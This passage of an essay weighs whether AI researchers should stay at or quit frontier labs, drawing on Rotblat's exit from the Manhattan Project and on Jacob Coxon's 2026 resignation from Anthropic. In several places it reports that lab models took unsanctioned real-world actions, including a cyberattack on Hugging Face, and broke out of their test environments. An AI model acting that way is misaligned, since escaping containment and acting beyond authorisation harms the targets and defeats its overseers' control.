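It is unclear whether the rival is less careful. According to Fortune, by September 2026 models in internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. This does not prove that the two companies are equally careless, or that others are any better, but an employee who joined either one because it was the careful lab now has a reason to check. It is also unclear whether the winner would use its lead well. According to the post against lab jobs, the leading companies spend most of their resources on making superintelligence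 work and far less on making it safe. If that is right, winning the race would do little for safety.

The claim about the chance of slowing down together is the one most likely to change visibly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed a letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A signatory can reasonably think that R still holds, since the tools do not exist yet. By the same reasoning, R would no longer hold once governments had the tools and used them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models, as CTech reported.

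### Mistaken races

The bomb scientists were wrong about how close their rival was. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942, partly because its experts expected one to take three or four years and the war effort needed the materials and labour elsewhere. Los Alamos opened in 1943, so Rotblat's R was already false when he arrived, but he didn't find out until late 1944.

Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg spent seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies in his first summer, and he and his colleagues became preoccupied with deterring such an attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles,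 when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg later wrote that they had been working "on a wrong problem" and had made the danger worse.

In both cases, people who dreaded the weapons helped to speed up their development, and secrecy kept corrected information about the rival from spreading. Groves tried to keep the news about Germany from his scientists, and the government classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret. An AI researcher who stays at a lab because of a race should therefore ask someone other than their employer how close the rival is.

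The best reply is that this race is clearly real. AI companies sell their models to the public, so anyone can test how far behind a competitor is. The physicists' fear was also reasonable given what they knew in 1939. If they had ignored it and it had proved correct, Hitler might have had the only bomb. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first bomb, but it took four years.

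This reply shows that AI companies have rivals, but not whether those rivals would continue at the same speed if the leaders slowed down. The second question matters more to someone deciding whether to leave, and tests of existing models cannot resolve it.

### Exit conditions

Some of Rotblat's admirers have drawn a practice from his story. Before joining a project, they write down why they are joining and what would make them leave (their exit conditions), and show the notes to someone they trust. Wilson's case suggests why a clear reason for joining is not enough. He had thought hard about Germany before he joined, yet he kept working after it surrendered.

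The same readers advise watching for features of Los Alamos that made doubts easy to put off: secrecy, urgency, admiration for the leaders, and little contact with outsiders. Rotblat, a foreigner who lived for a time with the Chadwicks, was less immersed in life there than most. One person who replied to Elmore suggested living well below a lab salary and keeping friends elsewhere, so that leaving would be easier. They also proposed announcing "yellow lines", at which one would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which one would leave.

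Suppose a capabilities researcher joins a lab because she thinks it is more careful than its rivals. She writes down three conditions:

- I will leave if the company releases a model without first publishing the results of every danger test that its safety policy requires today.
- I will leave if safety research gets less than a tenth of the company's computing power for two quarters in a row.
- I will leave if a treaty with inspections covers every company whose models match ours and my team is still trying to get round its limits.

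The computing condition is the easiest to explain away, despite looking precise, because the company decides what counts as safety research. If managers reclassify a project that makes the chatbot both safer and more popular as safety research, safety's share of computing goes up even though nobody's work has changed. She may also not have access to the figures. She could improve the condition by listing the kinds of project that count and treating a refusal to show her the numbers as a failure to meet it.

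She can see whether governments have signed the treaty, but she can always tell herself that the other side will cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating. In fact, the Americans had destroyed their weapons. She should therefore decide beforehand whom she would trust to judge whether the other side is cheating, such as the treaty's inspectors.

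The testing condition is the hardest to get around. She can keep a dated copy of the policy, and anyone can see whether the company has published the results. If the company rewrites the policy, her colleagues will tell her that the new tests are better, and the word "today" keeps her from accepting that too easily. But they may be right, in which case she would be leaving over a test that no longer mattered. She could make this one a yellow line, but then she would be judging the excuse when she had most reason to believe it.

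A lab could also grow steadily more reckless without crossing any of her lines. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that there will probably be no single tipping point. She can partly guard against this by writing down each January whether she would take the job now, and why, and sending the note to a friend outside the company who has kept the earlier versions.

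## The case for staying, and what departures have achieved

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on making AI models do what people intend. He kept his job after writing publicly in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the same post, which appears in full in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about future AI that improves itself.

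Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern rises with their seniority. He thinks the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. These statements don't explain much about why their writers personally stay, but people in their position have several good arguments for staying.

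### Someone else will do the work

If a researcher leaves, the lab will hire another one. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers and replaces a leaver after three months with someone 90% as productive. Over two years it loses:

- 3 researcher-months while the job is empty;
- 2.1 researcher-months over the other 21 months, because the new person gets 10% less done.

That makes 5.1 researcher-months out of 24,000, or about 0.02% of the lab's output. It puts the lab roughly four hours behind.

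One reply is that good researchers are scarce. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that Meta offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Such offers would make little sense if a company could find someone nearly as good within three months. But suppose a researcher who leaves does the work of ten people, her job stays empty for a year, and her replacement is half as good. The lab then loses 180 researcher-months, or 0.75% of its output, which is still less than six days' work.

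A departing researcher's replacement may also come from another lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in a single month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Moves like these leave the total amount of capabilities research about the same, so a researcher who wants to reduce it has to leave the field. Even leaving the field will matter less as AI takes over the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that AIs already write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

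The direct effect is so small that almost any indirect effect outweighs it. If ten colleagues follow her out and the lab replaces them on the same terms, it loses 56 researcher-months, or 0.23%. A policy change could have a far larger effect. If the lab paused for one month, it would lose 1,000 researcher-months, so a resignation with a 0.5% chance of causing such a pause has the same expected effect as the vacancy. If the pause covered five labs of that size, a 0.1% chance would be enough.

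The same calculation applies to someone who stays. If she has a 0.5% chance of persuading her managers to pause for a month, she does as much good as she would by leaving quietly. A resignation that made a pause less likely could do harm on the same scale. The work the lab would lose without her hardly matters, so she has to judge whether she would have more influence inside the lab or outside it.

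All of this concerns only the consequences of staying or leaving. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that the gang had another driver ready, and some researchers feel that being replaceable wouldn't excuse them either for helping to build something that might kill everyone.

### Safety research and pressure from inside

Safety researchers inside a lab can work on its newest models and get their methods into its products. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his achievements there, according to Gizmodo. A vacancy also does more damage on a small team. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers in the example work on safety, losing one of them reduces the lab's safety output by 0.21%, ten times the percentage by which a capabilities researcher's exit reduces the lab's total output.

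But Marks said this work has so far given researchers no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Outsiders can also do some of the work. METR, an independent research organisation, showed in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face was worse than people had first understood.

Insiders can also press their employers to slow down, as some scientists on the bomb project tried to do in 1945, after Rotblat had left. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, addressed a report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Franck, Szilard and five colleagues warned that the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race if it used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington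 but did not get to see Stimson. Compton forwarded it with a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives a quick end to the war would save. A few days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the version dated 17 July, the day after the first test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had made public in detail. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller consulted Oppenheimer and decided not to circulate it. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

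Neither the Franck Report nor the petition changed how the government used the bomb. The scientists had more success after the war, when they could argue in public instead of having to go through Groves. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote much of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and veterans of the project lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. Staying had given them the knowledge and standing to do this.

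AI researchers can appeal directly to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the more than 1,300 signatories of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development included Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki. The US government did not quickly change its position. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not.

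Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. The companies were also investigating their models' recent break-ins, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. OpenAI nevertheless began training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August.

The company may also listen to its employees and then lobby for the opposite of what they want. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. The signatories could have applied more pressure by threatening to stop work, since no lab could replace hundreds of people in three months, but they did not.

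### Who is left when the worried people go

A lab that loses its most worried employees may become less careful. OpenAI is the usual example. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by August. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI until 2026, later wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

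This fits the argument, but Leike said he left because safety had already "taken a backseat to shiny products", so carelessness may have caused the departures at least as much as it resulted from them. Anthropic kept many of its worried staff, but its leaders still abandoned a unilateral commitment in the company's safety policy in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Its models broke out of their test environments too. The argument is much stronger for someone who can block a release than for someone who can only object to it.

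### The good that AI could do

The models that researchers fear can also prove theorems and may help cure diseases. If advanced AI would save lives, more people will die if it is delayed, and a researcher who quits because of the danger should consider those deaths too.

Delay would still save lives in expectation if the danger is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate and delay would reduce it significantly. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, but it would save more lives than that in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by over 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is close to zero can reasonably reject the delay, but anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10% needs to explain why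 an extra year of safety research would not remove even a tenth of the risk.

One researcher's work brings both the benefits and the danger slightly closer, so she faces much the same trade-off as the whole industry. She may also be able to do medical research with existing models, without helping to build the next one.

### Earlier resignations

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Leike's resignation from OpenAI a year later instead moved safety research to another frontier lab, because he went to Anthropic. TechCrunch's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* reports that Andrea Vallone, another senior OpenAI safety researcher, later joined him there.

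Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 was harder to act on. He warned that "the world is in peril", but CNN (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving and referred only vaguely to the company.

Some departures have influenced later ones. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI, named her colleague Miles Brundage's exit as one factor in her own, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. The effect can take a long time to appear. Coxon noticed safety researchers leaving OpenAI while he worked there but was not alarmed. In 2026 one of them, Kokotajlo, took a walk with him through the Berkeley campus and urged him to quit.

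### Jacob Coxon

Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile drawing on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes his background. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and become excited about AI when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He traded commodities for a time before joining OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before other teams shape its behaviour. He assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to.

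In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about the risks. After that summer's break-ins he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to safety research, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

Coxon then posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but carried on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American labs more likely, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

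He told Axios (*Scoop*) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He kept his OpenAI equity, so his warning went against his financial interest there too.

Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here", and Marks backed much of what he had written. However, Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, while Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is much sooner. Some coverage described Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as a current Anthropic researcher, but according to the profile he had quit its safety team in August.

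Critics complained that Coxon had not exposed anything. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring warnings. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed no private information about their practices.

They are right that Coxon disclosed no specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and he rejects the label "whistleblower". He had spent only four months at the company. But his objection was that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and evidence of misconduct would not have settled that. Forlini is less fair in writing that Coxon doesn't say what to do.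 Coxon suggested agreements between labs and, if necessary, a temporary ban on improving models, though he gave few details.

Coxon's resignation posts mention neither Rotblat nor the Manhattan Project. The profile compares him with Oppenheimer, but he has more in common with Rotblat:

| | Rotblat, 1944 | Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for joining | To deter a German bomb | Excitement about AI's progress; later, Anthropic's reputation for safety |
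| What changed | He learned that Germany had no bomb programme | Models hacked outside systems, and he decided no company could handle the next stage alone |
| Freedom to speak | Security officials made him hide his reasons | He published them the day he resigned |
| Cost | Suspicion of spying and, by his account, the loss of his notes | Anthropic equity that would have vested in two months |
| What followed | Work on the bomb continued; he helped to found Pugwash in 1957 | A huge audience within days, and support from colleagues who stayed |

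### What his resignation changed

Rotblat's departure did nothing to stop the bomb. Because his cover story hid his reasons for leaving, his colleagues could not argue with them or follow his example.

Coxon's first post spread quickly and had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Leike's had drawn about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because people still inside the labs confirmed it. If so, his exit worked partly because Hubinger and Marks had stayed. Lichtenberg points instead to the timing, since Americans had already turned against data centres, and warns that a claim can spread because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. The Hugging Face attack had also given people a concrete example of what Coxon feared.

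The political effects are harder to determine. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause advanced AI, but had announced it the week before Coxon resigned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September published an essay calling for a slower pace, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Pachocki had already called for restraint two days before Coxon's post.

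That summer, before Coxon resigned, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they improved monitoring after the break-ins, Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon therefore did not cause the pauses.

Coxon's resignation may also have done some harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere but calls the episode "very bad for the AI ecosystem". He expects people who want faster progress to dismiss all safety concerns as talk of doom, which would make it harder to deal with cyberattacks and other dangers short of extinction. It is too early to know whether he is right, but such a backlash could outweigh a resignation's benefits.

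The clearest example of officials seeking Coxon out comes from the New York City Council, whose speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside Kokotajlo, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and representatives of the companies. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, notes that the hearing also followed a string of AI break-ins, including at federal agencies, so the council had other reasons to hold it. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

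One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The bill could encourage people with evidence of lawbreaking to come forward, but Coxon would have received nothing because he did not accuse anyone of breaking a law.
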